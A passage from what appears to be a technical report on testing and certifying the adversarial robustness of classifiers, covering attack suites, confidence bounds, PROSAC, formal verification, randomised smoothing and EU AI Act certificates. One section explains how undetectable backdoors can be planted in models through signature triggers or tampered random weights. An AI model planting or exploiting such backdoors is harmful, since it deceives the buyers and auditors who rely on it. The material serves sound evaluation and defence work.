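The rating can also go out of date in a day. If the expert publishes the attack program, a proficient user could repeat the attack within hours, and it would then score a total of 3 under the white-box assumption. Smart-card evaluators for this reason score discovering an attack separately from repeating it, and an attack laboratory could do the same.

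When a laboratory cannot lower the score enough to refute a claim, it can still use the five factors to describe its attempt. It might report that one expert with the weights, unlimited access and standard equipment spent three weeks without bringing the score below 57 per cent. This describes the effort better than the number of days alone, but it does not guarantee that another expert would also fail. Common Criteria laboratories have missed flaws in certified chips.

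### Repeatable methods and open-ended search

Accreditation favours methods that another laboratory can repeat, but the best adaptive attack may depend on an idea that nobody else would have had. Other laboratories can still check the result, because checking an adversarial example is much easier than finding one. A laboratory that reduces a product's score to 37 per cent can save every altered image, and anyone with the product can check the images without knowing how the laboratory found them. If the product uses random numbers, whoever checks the images has to submit each one several times and compare averages.

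Only successful attacks are repeatable in this way. If the analysts find none, another laboratory can use their notes and programs to confirm that those programs fail, but it can't confirm that a better analyst would have failed too. A high score after adaptive testing therefore depends much more on the analysts' skill than a low score does.

This can be unfair to developers. If two of them sell equally robust classifiers, but one hires an excellent laboratory and the other a mediocre one, the first product may get the lower score and lose the sale. Developers who understand this will look for mediocre laboratories. The buyer can reduce the problem by choosing the laboratory, or by having the same team attack all the competing products for the same number of days. For ranking many products, the fixed suite of attacks is fairer, as long as its users remember that it may favour an unusual defence.

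AI agents might eventually offer a compromise, since two laboratories can give the same agent the same instructions and computing budget. But an agent can behave differently from one run to the next, and the company that provides the model it runs on may withdraw that model before the certificate expires.

### When developers train against the suite

Once a suite is public and commercially important, developers will use it during development. Some of this use is helpful, because a developer who runs AutoAttack before release may find a fault that would otherwise have reached customers.

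Scores can become inflated when a developer uses a test suite to choose which version of a model to keep. Suppose a developer trains 30 versions of a network, runs the same suite on each and sells the one with the highest score. That version may be more robust than the others, but it may also have adversarial examples that this particular suite happens to miss. In that case, a laboratory that uses the same suite will confirm the inflated score, even on new images.

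Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the attack that supplies its examples, so if that attack is weak, a stronger one may still get through. Tramèr and colleagues say this is probably why ME-Net with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. The attack ME-Net's developers used in training did not average over the random pixel deletions, so the network never learned from the worst cases.

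A developer can also build the defence around the suite's goal. Yu and colleagues say that dummy-class defences exploit the way standard attacks define success. Their results show a large effect, but they don't show that anyone intended to cheat. A developer could innocently arrive at the same design because it scores better on the suite.

Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They conclude that attacks from earlier work are only a sanity check and that adaptive attacks should be the main evidence. This may slightly undervalue the AutoAttack suite, which lowered nearly every score in its first large test and took far less work than investigating each model separately. It remains a good first test for models whose developers did not use it during development.

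Keeping the suite secret would make it harder to train against, but readers could not tell which attacks a product had survived. A laboratory could instead publish its standard suite and hold back a few extra attacks, which it changes regularly. When a secret attack succeeds, the altered images prove the result. If they all fail, the laboratory should describe them in the report and then retire them, because the next developer will be able to train against them.

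## From scores to a statement that holds

A hypothetical audit shows how strong a conclusion each kind of result can support. A small classifier sorts photographs of waste for a recycling plant. The claim uses an L-infinity budget of 2/255 and a pass mark of 60 per cent. The laboratory draws 1,000 photographs at random from the plant's cameras.

| Result | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer with no attack | 920 | 92% |
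| Right answer after the attack suite | 620 | 62% |
| Right answer after an adaptive attack as well | 410 | 41% |
| Proof that no allowed change alters the right answer | 380 | 38% |

The 380 photographs with a proof are all among the 410 survivors, because no attack can succeed where a correct proof exists. For the other 30 survivors, the laboratory has neither an adversarial example nor a proof. True robust accuracy on these 1,000 photographs therefore lies between 38 and 41 per cent. But the plant needs a result for the photographs its cameras will take next year, so the laboratory also has to allow for sampling error.

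### A ceiling from attacks and a floor from proofs

With a share p of n random inputs, the usual approximate confidence limits are:

p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a one-sided limit at 95 per cent confidence, z is 1.645. The suite's result has p = 0.62 and n = 1,000, so the square root is 0.0153 and the margin is about 2.5 percentage points. The audit then supports these limits on true robust accuracy among the plant's photographs:

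- after the suite alone, at most about 64.5 per cent
- after the adaptive attack, at most about 43.6 per cent
- from the proofs, at least about 35.5 per cent

The ceilings are valid even though nobody knows how many of the 1,000 photographs are truly robust. That number cannot exceed the number that survived the attack, so a ceiling calculated from the survivors may be too high but not too low. The ceiling holds even if the analysts tuned their attack on the same photographs.

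The suite's results do not establish a lower bound on robust accuracy above zero. All 620 survivors might have adversarial examples that the suite missed. Earlier audits of published defences have found adversarial examples for every input that had survived the original tests. This limit is easy to overlook. Goodfellow and Papernot warned about the limits of testing, but in the same article they wrote that high accuracy against their own attack library "conclusively shows that the defense is strong".

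Each of these limits has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the final floor and ceiling both hold with at least 90 per cent confidence. For 95 per cent confidence that both hold, z rises to 1.96 and the range widens to about 35 to 44 per cent.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Sampling error cannot explain the fall from 62 to 41 per cent, because both figures come from the same photographs. For 210 of them, the laboratory has an altered image that the classifier misclassifies. Even if the two scores had come from separate samples of 1,000, the 21-point gap would be more than nine times its standard error of 2.2 points.

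The suite missed adversarial examples that existed, and it would miss them on new photographs too. If the laboratory ran the suite on 100,000 photographs and 62 per cent survived, the one-sided limits would be 61.7 and 62.3 per cent. That would be a very precise estimate of the share of the plant's photographs that would survive this suite, but it would be about 20 points above the true robust accuracy.

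More photographs help once the laboratory has run a strong attack and obtained the proofs. With 10,000 photographs and the same shares, the ceiling would fall to 41.8 per cent and the floor would rise to 37.2. But a laboratory with money for either 9,000 more photographs or two more weeks of adaptive attacks should usually choose the attacks.

### Applying the pass mark

Three common decision rules give different answers for the suite's result:

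| Decision rule | After the suite | After the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pass if the score is at least 60% | Pass (62%) | Fail (41%) |
| Pass if the lower one-sided limit is at least 60% | Fail (59.5%) | Fail (38.4%) |
| Fail only if the upper one-sided limit is below 60% | Pass (64.5%) | Fail (43.6%) |

Under the rule based on the lower limit, a product needs about 626 survivors out of 1,000, so the developer bears the risk of an unlucky sample. The rule based on the upper limit instead leaves the buyer with the risk of a lucky sample. A buyer who wants assurance should ask for the lower limit, and the developer can respond by building in some margin or paying for a larger sample.

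However, even the strictest decision rule only guards against a lucky sample. Suppose the laboratory had tested 2,000 photographs and 1,240 had survived the suite. The score would still be 62 per cent, but the lower limit would be 60.2 per cent and the classifier would pass. Even so, the adaptive attack would have reduced the score to 41 per cent. The contract should therefore wait until the adaptive work is finished and apply the decision rule to the number of photographs that survive every attack.

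A pass under these rules applies to measured robust accuracy. If the buyer wants the same assurance about true robust accuracy, the laboratory has to apply the lower limit to the proofs, and it would need about 626 proofs instead of 380.

### PROSAC: a guarantee against a named attack

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal version of this reasoning. The name stands for "Provably Safe Certification", but no certification body is involved. The method accounts for an attacker who chooses better attack settings than the laboratory did.

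They fix the attack, the norm and the budget, and list a finite set of settings. For each setting λ, the risk R(λ) is the share of all inputs in the population that the classifier gets right before the attack and wrong after it. The method starts from the assumption that the classifier is unsafe, meaning that R(λ) exceeds a limit α for at least one setting. It then works as follows:

1. Run the attack at each setting on n random inputs and record the share it breaks, r(λ).
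2. For each setting, compute a p-value, which bounds the chance of breaking so few inputs if the true risk were above α.
3. Take the largest of these p-values.
4. Declare the classifier safe only if this largest value is no greater than a chosen error rate ζ.

The p-value for one setting is the smaller of two bounds:

exp(−n × [r log(r/α) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − α))])

e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈n × r⌉)

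Bin(n, α) is the number of broken inputs among n if each has a chance α of breaking, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up. Because the classifier must pass at every setting, adding settings does not make a lucky pass more likely. Feng and colleagues used α = 10 per cent, ζ = 5 per cent and 1,000 ImageNet images, so a classifier passes only if the attack breaks no more than about 80 images at its most damaging setting.

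Running an attack at every setting is slow, so they use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new setting based on the results so far. They tighten the threshold slightly to allow for the chance that this search misses the worst setting. In a trial with 100 combinations of settings, this approach gave a more cautious p-value than searching all of them.

The guarantee covers the whole population the inputs came from, not only the sample. But it holds only for one named attack, at one budget and norm, with settings from the list. Feng and colleagues tested two gradient attacks, PGD and a variant with momentum, and two attacks that need only queries, GenAttack and Bandit. A result for PGD does not carry over to an attack with a different loss, let alone to one that an analyst designs for the product.

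For example, the recycling classifier has an ordinary accuracy of 92 per cent and a pass mark of 60, so an attack may break at most 32 per cent of all photographs. The suite, treated as a single attack with fixed settings, broke 30 per cent. With 1,000 photographs the p-value is about 0.25, so the classifier would not qualify as safe under PROSAC. With 10,000 photographs and the same share broken, the p-value would be far below 0.05 and the classifier would qualify as safe against the suite. That result would be correct, but the adaptive attack would still leave only 41 per cent of the answers right.

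PROSAC's definition of risk counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, so a classifier that is always wrong has a risk of zero and passes. A report should therefore give ordinary accuracy beside any PROSAC result. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not limit how often it rejects a safe classifier.

The PROSAC paper presents its method as a way for developers to meet obligations such as those in the EU's AI Act. The method can usefully replace a vague claim about a named attack with a precise one, but it cannot give a lower bound on true robust accuracy because it tests only the changes that the attack tries.

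### Proof by bounding the output

Formal verification computes a range that must contain the network's output for every allowed change to the input, instead of trying inputs individually. The simplest method, interval analysis, tracks the smallest and largest values each quantity could take.

A tiny network with two input values, a and b, is enough to show the calculation. Its hidden layer has two neurons, each of which replaces a negative result with zero (a step called ReLU):

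h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a − b)

g = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The classifier is right when g is above 0. At the input (0.5, 0.4), h₁ is 0.9, h₂ is 0.1 and g is 0.3. The table shows the ranges at each stage of the network for two L-infinity budgets.

| Quantity | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| b | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
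| a − b | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| g | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.6 |

At a budget of 0.05, g cannot fall below 0.1, which proves that no attack, including any future one, can find an adversarial example for this input within that budget. At a budget of 0.1, the range for g includes negative numbers, so interval analysis cannot show whether an adversarial example exists.

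In fact the network is robust at 0.1 too. The lower end of the range combines the smallest h₁, which needs a = 0.4, with the largest h₂, which needs a = 0.6, and a cannot have both values. Interval analysis loses track of such connections. The remedy is to split the problem according to whether the second neuron is active:

- If a is at least b, then h₂ = a − b, so g = (a + b) − (a − b) − 0.5 = 2b − 0.5. Since b is at least 0.3, g is at least 0.1.
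- If a is less than b, then h₂ = 0, so g = a + b − 0.5. Since a + b is at least 0.7, g is at least 0.2.

Both cases give a positive g, which completes the proof.

Splitting is powerful but slow, because each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, and thirty can produce more than a billion. This growth reflects the fact that exact verification is NP-hard. Because neurons can act as switches, someone can build a network in which finding an adversarial example amounts to solving a logic puzzle, and no known method solves all such puzzles quickly. That is the worst case, however, and verification software succeeds on many networks, especially those trained to be easy to verify.

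A tool that stops before it has tried every case may return no answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which always determine whether an adversarial example exists, from conservative methods, which either prove that none exists or give no answer. A laboratory should count every input without an answer as unverified, so verified accuracy can be far below true robust accuracy.

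The same approach works for classifiers that do not process images. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2022), in *Certifying Machine Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, turn the classifier and the attacker into a computer program and compute ranges for everything the program could do. The attacker follows rules that each have a cost. For example, one rule lets the attacker lower a value between 0 and 10 by up to 1 at a cost of 5, so an attacker with a budget of 10 can use it twice. This suits loan applications or malware, where some details are easier to fake than others and the L-infinity norm means little. They applied the method to decision trees, logistic regression and networks with one hidden layer, and report that the computed error rate usually matched the actual one exactly.

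### Current tools and the networks they handle

An annual competition tests verification tools on shared problems and hardware. A correct proof or adversarial example earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks α,β-CROWN first, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN bounds each neuron between straight lines, which keeps some of the relationships between neurons that intervals lose. It adjusts those lines to tighten the result, then splits the problem into cases where necessary.

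The problem sizes below, from the previous year's competition, give an idea of scale (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

| Network's task | Weights and other parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
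| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | About 4,000 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | About 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the problems researchers set, which tools did not necessarily solve. Some problems for the largest network let the attacker change only one pixel. The transformers were tested against an L-infinity budget of only 1/255, and their designers had made them shallow and narrow so that tools might be able to verify them. They classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly.

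Computing time is manageable for networks of this kind. The rules allow, for example, 3.6 minutes for each of 100 inputs. At that rate, 1,000 photographs would take at most 60 hours on one machine. Longer time limits would settle some of the undecided inputs, but if the number of cases to check doubles with each neuron, ten times the computing power is enough for only three or four more neurons.

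A laboratory also has to check what "verified" means in a tool's output. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the entrant SobolBox samples points from the allowed region and may report that no adversarial example exists when the samples support this only with high confidence. Another tool, NNV, includes a faster method with a probabilistic guarantee. Both methods are useful, but a laboratory should not count their results as proofs.

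### Rounding errors in proofs

Most verification algorithms treat the network as a formula with exact numbers. But a computer running the network rounds after nearly every operation, and a 32-bit number keeps only about seven significant digits. If a proof gives g a lower limit of 0.0000001, rounding when the product runs could still make its answer wrong.

This problem has complicated the competition. Earlier editions accepted an adversarial example that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could prove that no adversarial example existed while another produced one, and both answers could count as correct under the rules. In 2026 the altered input had to satisfy the conditions exactly. If the network's output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers did not use that example to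 penalise another tool's proof. They admit that borderline cases may still give different results on different software.

A laboratory can estimate how much the product's rounding can change the scores and then require a margin, such as a lower limit for g of 0.001 instead of 0. PyRAT's developers state that their tool accounts for rounding. Neither measure helps if the proof is about the wrong network, such as the 32-bit original of a product that runs with 8-bit weights.

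### Proof by adding noise and taking a vote

With randomised smoothing, the product makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all with an ordinary network and answers with the most common class. A small adversarial change has little effect because the noise is much larger. The method does not require analysing the network's internals.

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, separately for each input value. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter prove that no change with an L2 size below R can alter the vote, where:

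R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90 per cent of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28. If the laboratory makes the cautious assumption that all the other votes go to one rival, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.90:

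R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32

The proof is based on the worst possible network that classifies 90 per cent of the noisy copies correctly. This network has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, 1.28 standard deviations away. If an attacker moves the input by 0.2 towards that boundary, the right class still gets about 68 per cent of the votes. At 0.32 the vote is tied. Any other network with the same 90 per cent would do at least as well, so the result needs no assumptions about how the network works.

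In practice the laboratory does not know p_A exactly, so it estimates it from a number of noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit. With σ = 0.25 and 99.9 per cent confidence, if 90,000 of 100,000 copies give the right class, the limit is just below 0.90 and the radius is still about 0.32. If 90 of 100 copies do, the limit is only about 0.775 and the radius falls to 0.19. Even if all 100,000 copies give the right class, the largest radius the laboratory can establish is about 0.95.

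Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 would take about 31 hours. Their method also allows a 0.1 per cent chance of error per image, so a laboratory should expect up to one false result among 1,000 and allow for it in the floor.

They report these results for ImageNet in 2019:

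| L2 radius | Verified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the photographs harder to recognise. The figures are old and come from 500 images, so they are better evidence of this trade-off than of what smoothing can now achieve.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it does not cover a network that the developer ships without the vote. The vote also slows down every prediction. With 100 copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds and the classifier withheld its answer for 12 per cent of photographs. With 10,000 copies, it withheld only 1 per cent. Even within the proven radius, an attacker may be able to make the vote so close that the classifier withholds its answer. If the claim counts withheld answers as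 wrong, the laboratory needs a stricter proof that the winning class stays well ahead.

Finally, an L2 radius covers only a small L-infinity budget. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the change has an L2 size of 1.74. A radius of 0.32 covers shifts of only about 1.5/255. To meet a claim at 8/255 this way, the developer would need much more noise and lose much more accuracy.

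### Verified and measured accuracy side by side

The small CIFAR-10 reference network sacrifices accuracy for a proven floor. Its verified accuracy is 32.24 per cent and its measured robust accuracy is 32.64 per cent. The leading RobustBench model at the same budget of 8/255 has a measured robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent and classifies more than twice as many unaltered photographs correctly, but it has no proven floor.

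If the 73.71 per cent is roughly correct, the second model is far more robust as well as more accurate, and most buyers would reasonably prefer it. The small network makes sense where a wrong assurance would be worse than a poor classifier, or where the task is so simple that a small network does it well.

Both kinds of proof cover only a small neighbourhood around each chosen input, a limit that Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out in 2017. The recycling laboratory can use its random sample to estimate how many future photographs would have a provable neighbourhood, but it cannot identify which ones in advance. The neighbourhoods also exclude some changes that leave the correct class the same, such as crushing a bottle, which puts its photograph far outside the budget.

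### Backdoors that nobody can find

The discussion so far applies to a developer who wants the classifier to be robust. A dishonest developer could instead plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets someone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a laboratory cannot detect some of these backdoors if certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

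| What the examiner has | Classifier | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist: some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse |
| All weights and the training data | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain problems about grids of points, called lattices, are hard in the worst case |
| All weights and the training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Finding a hidden, densely connected group in a random network of links is hard |

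The backdoor that works for any classifier uses a digital signature. The developer adds a component that reads part of the input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier and outputs whatever answer the developer wants. Only the holder of the key can produce a valid signature, so ordinary inputs never trigger the backdoor. An examiner who reads the code may notice the extra component but cannot feasibly find an input that triggers it, so a gradient attack would fail to find one.

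In the two white-box constructions, no component looks suspicious. The developer follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. No test that runs in a reasonable time can tell the altered numbers from random ones, even if the developer hands them over. For these networks, adding the same secret pattern to any input changes its class, so anyone who sees one original input and its altered version can work out the pattern.

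Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them, the result would look exactly like a robust classifier, yet every input would have an adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying robustness.

A correct proof that covers every change within the budget also covers the changes that trigger such a backdoor, provided they fit within that budget. But an efficient tool for producing such proofs would fail on the backdoored networks, so if it often succeeded on the clean ones, it could be used to tell the two apart. Where the theorem applies, no efficient tool can do that, so the tool must usually fail on clean networks too.

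Later work limits how far these results apply to present-day products. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that both white-box constructions from 2022 have only one hidden layer. They also note that, for the lattice-based one, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. An ordinary attack might then show that the network is not robust, even though nobody could tell that it contained a backdoor.

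Their own construction works for deep networks, and even an examiner with unlimited computing power could not detect it, apart from a small statistical error. It needs a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers within a limited range. But the key produces a different kind of adversarial example, in which a large change to the input barely changes the output. That could matter for face recognition, where the network should produce different outputs for different faces. The construction does not show that a small change can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

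Other backdoors are easier to recover. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies attackers who can influence training only through the labels on some of the data. If training can teach the network to recognise a trigger from such labels, an examiner with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the trigger too. But access to the weights does not give the examiner those examples, and the result excludes the 2022 constructions because they tamper with the random numbers.

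A buyer who suspects the developer of planting a backdoor has two partial remedies. The first is to have someone else supply the random numbers for training and check that the developer used them. Recording the developer's own numbers would not help, because tampered numbers look random too. This remedy works when the developer only provides computing power, but it is much harder when the developer also designs the training method. The second is randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input and averages the classifier's answers. It neutralises any backdoor triggered by changes that are small compared with the noise, but a developer who knows the noise level in advance can plant one that needs larger changes.

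In the recycling audit, the 380 proofs rule out a backdoor within 2/255 of the photographs they cover, regardless of who trained the network or what key they hold. For the 30 photographs that survived every attack but have no proof, the laboratory has to rely partly on the developer's honesty.

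## Issuing the certificate and keeping it true

Most people who rely on a robustness score will read only a sentence or two about it in a certificate, tender or brochure, not the laboratory's full report. Careless wording can lead them to believe the tests showed far more than they did.

### Two statements about RoadSign

Suppose the laboratory has finished its audit of RoadSign 4.2, the invented road-sign classifier. The evidence supports this statement:

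> From 7 to 30 September 2026, the laboratory tested RoadSign 4.2 (file hashes in annex A), including its smoothing filter and answer threshold. The 2,000 test images are a random sample of photographs of road signs that vehicle cameras took in Germany in daylight between March and August 2026. The attacker knows the weights and all code, may change each colour value by at most 8/255 and seeks any wrong or withheld answer. RoadSign answered correctly on 1,804 images with no attack, on 1,262 after version 3 of the attack suite, and on 1,184 (59.2 per cent) after adaptive attacks as well. Two experts spent 15 working days on the adaptive attacks. Annex B describes every attack, including those that failed. Under these attacks, RoadSign would classify between 57.0 and 61.4 per cent of such photographs correctly (95 per cent confidence, allowing only for the sampling of images). It therefore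 meets the requirement of 55 per cent under the agreed decision rule. Other attacks may lower the score further, by an amount the laboratory cannot estimate. The result does not cover stickers, rotated images, night-time photographs or any other version.

It does not support this one, which the developer might prefer for a brochure:

> An accredited laboratory has certified that RoadSign resists 63 per cent of adversarial attacks, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points.

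| Element | In the brochure | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "RoadSign" | The laboratory tested one set of files. Version 4.3 may have different weaknesses. |
| Population | Not stated | The score applies to daylight photographs from Germany and could be much lower at night. |
| Threat model | "Adversarial attacks" | The phrase includes stickers, which the laboratory did not test. |
| Attacks | 63 per cent | This is the score after the suite alone. Adaptive attacks reduced it to 59.2 per cent. |
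| Effort | Not stated | Readers cannot tell three weeks of expert work from an afternoon with a software library. |
| Date | Not stated | Readers cannot tell which published attacks came too late for the laboratory to try. |
| Uncertainty | "Margin of error of 2 percentage points" | The margin covers only the choice of images, but it suggests that true robust accuracy is at least 61 per cent. |

The brochure also uses the word "certified", although the laboratory only tested the product. The 63 per cent score is a share of images, not of attempts, so the phrase "resists 63 per cent of adversarial attacks" wrongly suggests that an attacker fails nearly two times out of three. The laboratory has altered versions of 620 images that RoadSign normally gets right, and each one fools it every time. An attacker who can choose the photograph will choose one like those.

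### What a certification body adds

A certification body working under ISO/IEC 17065 assigns someone who took no part in the testing to review the evidence and decide whether the product conforms. This person may notice that the developer supplied the test images, or that the score was still falling when the adaptive attacks stopped. The body also has a continuing contract with the developer, who must report changes to the product. It can recheck the product and withdraw the certificate. A laboratory's report, by contrast, only records what happened in September 2026.

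The certification body can't add evidence by reading the laboratory's report. If the laboratory missed adversarial examples for 200 of the 1,184 surviving images, the body's reviewer will miss them too.

A certificate can also lose information if it shortens the laboratory's statement. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page requires the certificate for a system assessed under that annex to give the conclusions of the examination, any conditions on its validity and the data needed to identify the system. The certificate and its annexes must contain all information relevant to evaluating conformity. The provision doesn't mention a norm, a budget or a list of attacks. A careful notified body could supply these details by attaching the laboratory's statement, using the file hashes to identify the system and making the population and threat model conditions of validity.

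### What ends a result's validity

| Event | Effect on the result | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The old results and proofs describe a different network | A full audit on new images |
| Fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of data) | The network may lose robustness even if its ordinary accuracy improves | A full audit on new images |
| Quantisation (rounding the weights to fewer bits) | Borderline images may change class, and gradients may vanish | Repeat the attacks and proofs on the rounded version |
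| Changed answer threshold | RoadSign answers some altered images that it used to withhold, or the reverse | Recount the saved results, then attack with the new threshold |
| Changed preprocessing | Old adversarial examples may stop working and new ones may appear | Repeat the attacks through the new step |
| Shift in inputs | The score no longer describes the images in use | Test a new sample |
| Newly published attack | The product is the same, but its measured score may be too high | Run the attack on the images that survived |

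After a change to the product, a developer may suggest a quick check in which the laboratory resubmits its saved adversarial examples. This can reveal that the new version is weak but can't show that it is robust, because the laboratory designed those examples for the old weights. Suppose the developer fine-tunes RoadSign, the new version still gets 1,804 unaltered images right, and only 240 of the 620 saved examples still fool it. The score appears to have risen from 59 to 78 per cent, but a new attack might find just as many adversarial examples for the new weights as the laboratory found for the old ones.

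A shift in inputs is harder to notice because no file changes and every hash still matches. Suppose 30 per cent of the photographs in service are taken at dusk, and RoadSign's score on those is only 35 per cent. The overall score is then 0.7 × 59.2 + 0.3 × 35, or about 52 per cent, which is below the pass mark. Monitoring software can detect that the photographs have become darker, but measuring the new score requires correct labels and another round of attacks.

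If a newly published attack lowers RoadSign's score to 20 per cent, the laboratory's report is still accurate, because it records which attacks the laboratory ran and when. The product is also no weaker than it was on the day of the test. But a certificate that presents RoadSign as currently conforming becomes misleading, and someone has to correct it.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the AI Act's listed uses, such as biometrics, and five years for AI in regulated products. The developer can request extensions of up to the same length, each after a re-assessment. If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the developer corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must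 give reasons for its decision, and the developer can appeal.

The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is roughly a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. The Digital Omnibus did not change the rules on duration, withdrawal or substantial modification.

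If a notified body has issued a certificate under Annex VII, the developer must tell it about any change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. This relies on the developer to recognise which changes matter, and a developer who regards a new answer threshold as routine maintenance may not report it. A contract can prevent this by requiring the developer to report any changed hash.

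The European Commission's *Article 43* page describes an exception for systems that continue to learn in service. Changes that the developer specified at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. The exception could work for a threshold that moves between two limits, if the laboratory attacked the product across that range. It works badly for open-ended retraining, because the laboratory cannot test weights that do not exist yet.

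The rules on modification don't cover a new attack, because the product has not changed. The notified body could still withdraw the certificate if the attack showed that the system no longer met the requirements. But Article 15 sets no pass mark, so the body would have to argue that the lower score was no longer "appropriate". Annex VII doesn't require the body to keep looking for attacks. The body must audit the developer's quality management system periodically, and it may test the product again during those audits but doesn't have to.

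The European Union did change some neighbouring rules in 2026:

- Periodic audits, with the option of further product tests, now also apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
- A high-risk system that also comes under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in that law. Since Article 15 treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter, some developers will deal with them by this route. One condition is that the developer's declaration demonstrates the protection Article 15 requires, which leaves open how to demonstrate it.
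- Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect need to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A face classifier first sold to private companies in November 2027 might therefore never need a certificate. Its developer would also have a reason not to replace an old network with a more robust one.

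Standards do not yet settle what a re-assessment should include. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard, on quality management, as published and the others as still in development.

Whether four years is too long depends on the kind of classifier. Later attacks have usually lowered the scores of plain adversarially trained networks by only a few points, so a certificate with some margin could stay accurate for several years. But the k-winners-take-all defence lost almost its entire score in the year it appeared. A notified body could reasonably give a plain adversarially trained network the full term and a network with an unusual added mechanism a much shorter one. Attacks are also becoming easier to produce as AI agents learn to write them, which is an argument for shorter terms generally.

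### Continuous certification

A certification body could keep testing after it issues a certificate, instead of choosing an expiry date and hoping that little changes. *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems Behavior* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) points out that software certification has faced a similar problem. Schemes from the 1980s tested a fixed program. When programs began to combine online services that could differ from one run to the next, researchers proposed schemes with monitoring and repeated checks. Anisetti and colleagues argue that machine learning causes a second crisis, which even those schemes can't handle.

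Their proposal describes a certification task by three things: the property to establish, the object to examine and the procedure for collecting evidence. They apply this separately to the training data, the training process and the finished model, and illustrate it with a malware detector that should withstand attack:

1. For the data, the examiner searches for poisoned samples, which an attacker has planted to mislead the training. The search finds none, so the data passes.
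2. For the process, the examiner checks the training code and saved intermediate versions for two protective techniques, randomised smoothing and adversarial training. Only smoothing is present, so the process fails.
3. For the model, the examiner sends altered samples to the detector and records its answers.

The process check is a poor test of robustness, because a smoothed classifier can have a mathematical guarantee without any adversarial training, and a developer can apply both smoothing and adversarial training badly. The result of an attack audit should depend on the attacks on the model, and the other two checks can suggest where to attack. Keeping the checks separate still helps with retesting, since a new attack requires repeating only the model check, while new training data requires repeating all three. The article presents a design with one worked example, so it does not show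 that continuous certification would catch failures sooner in practice.

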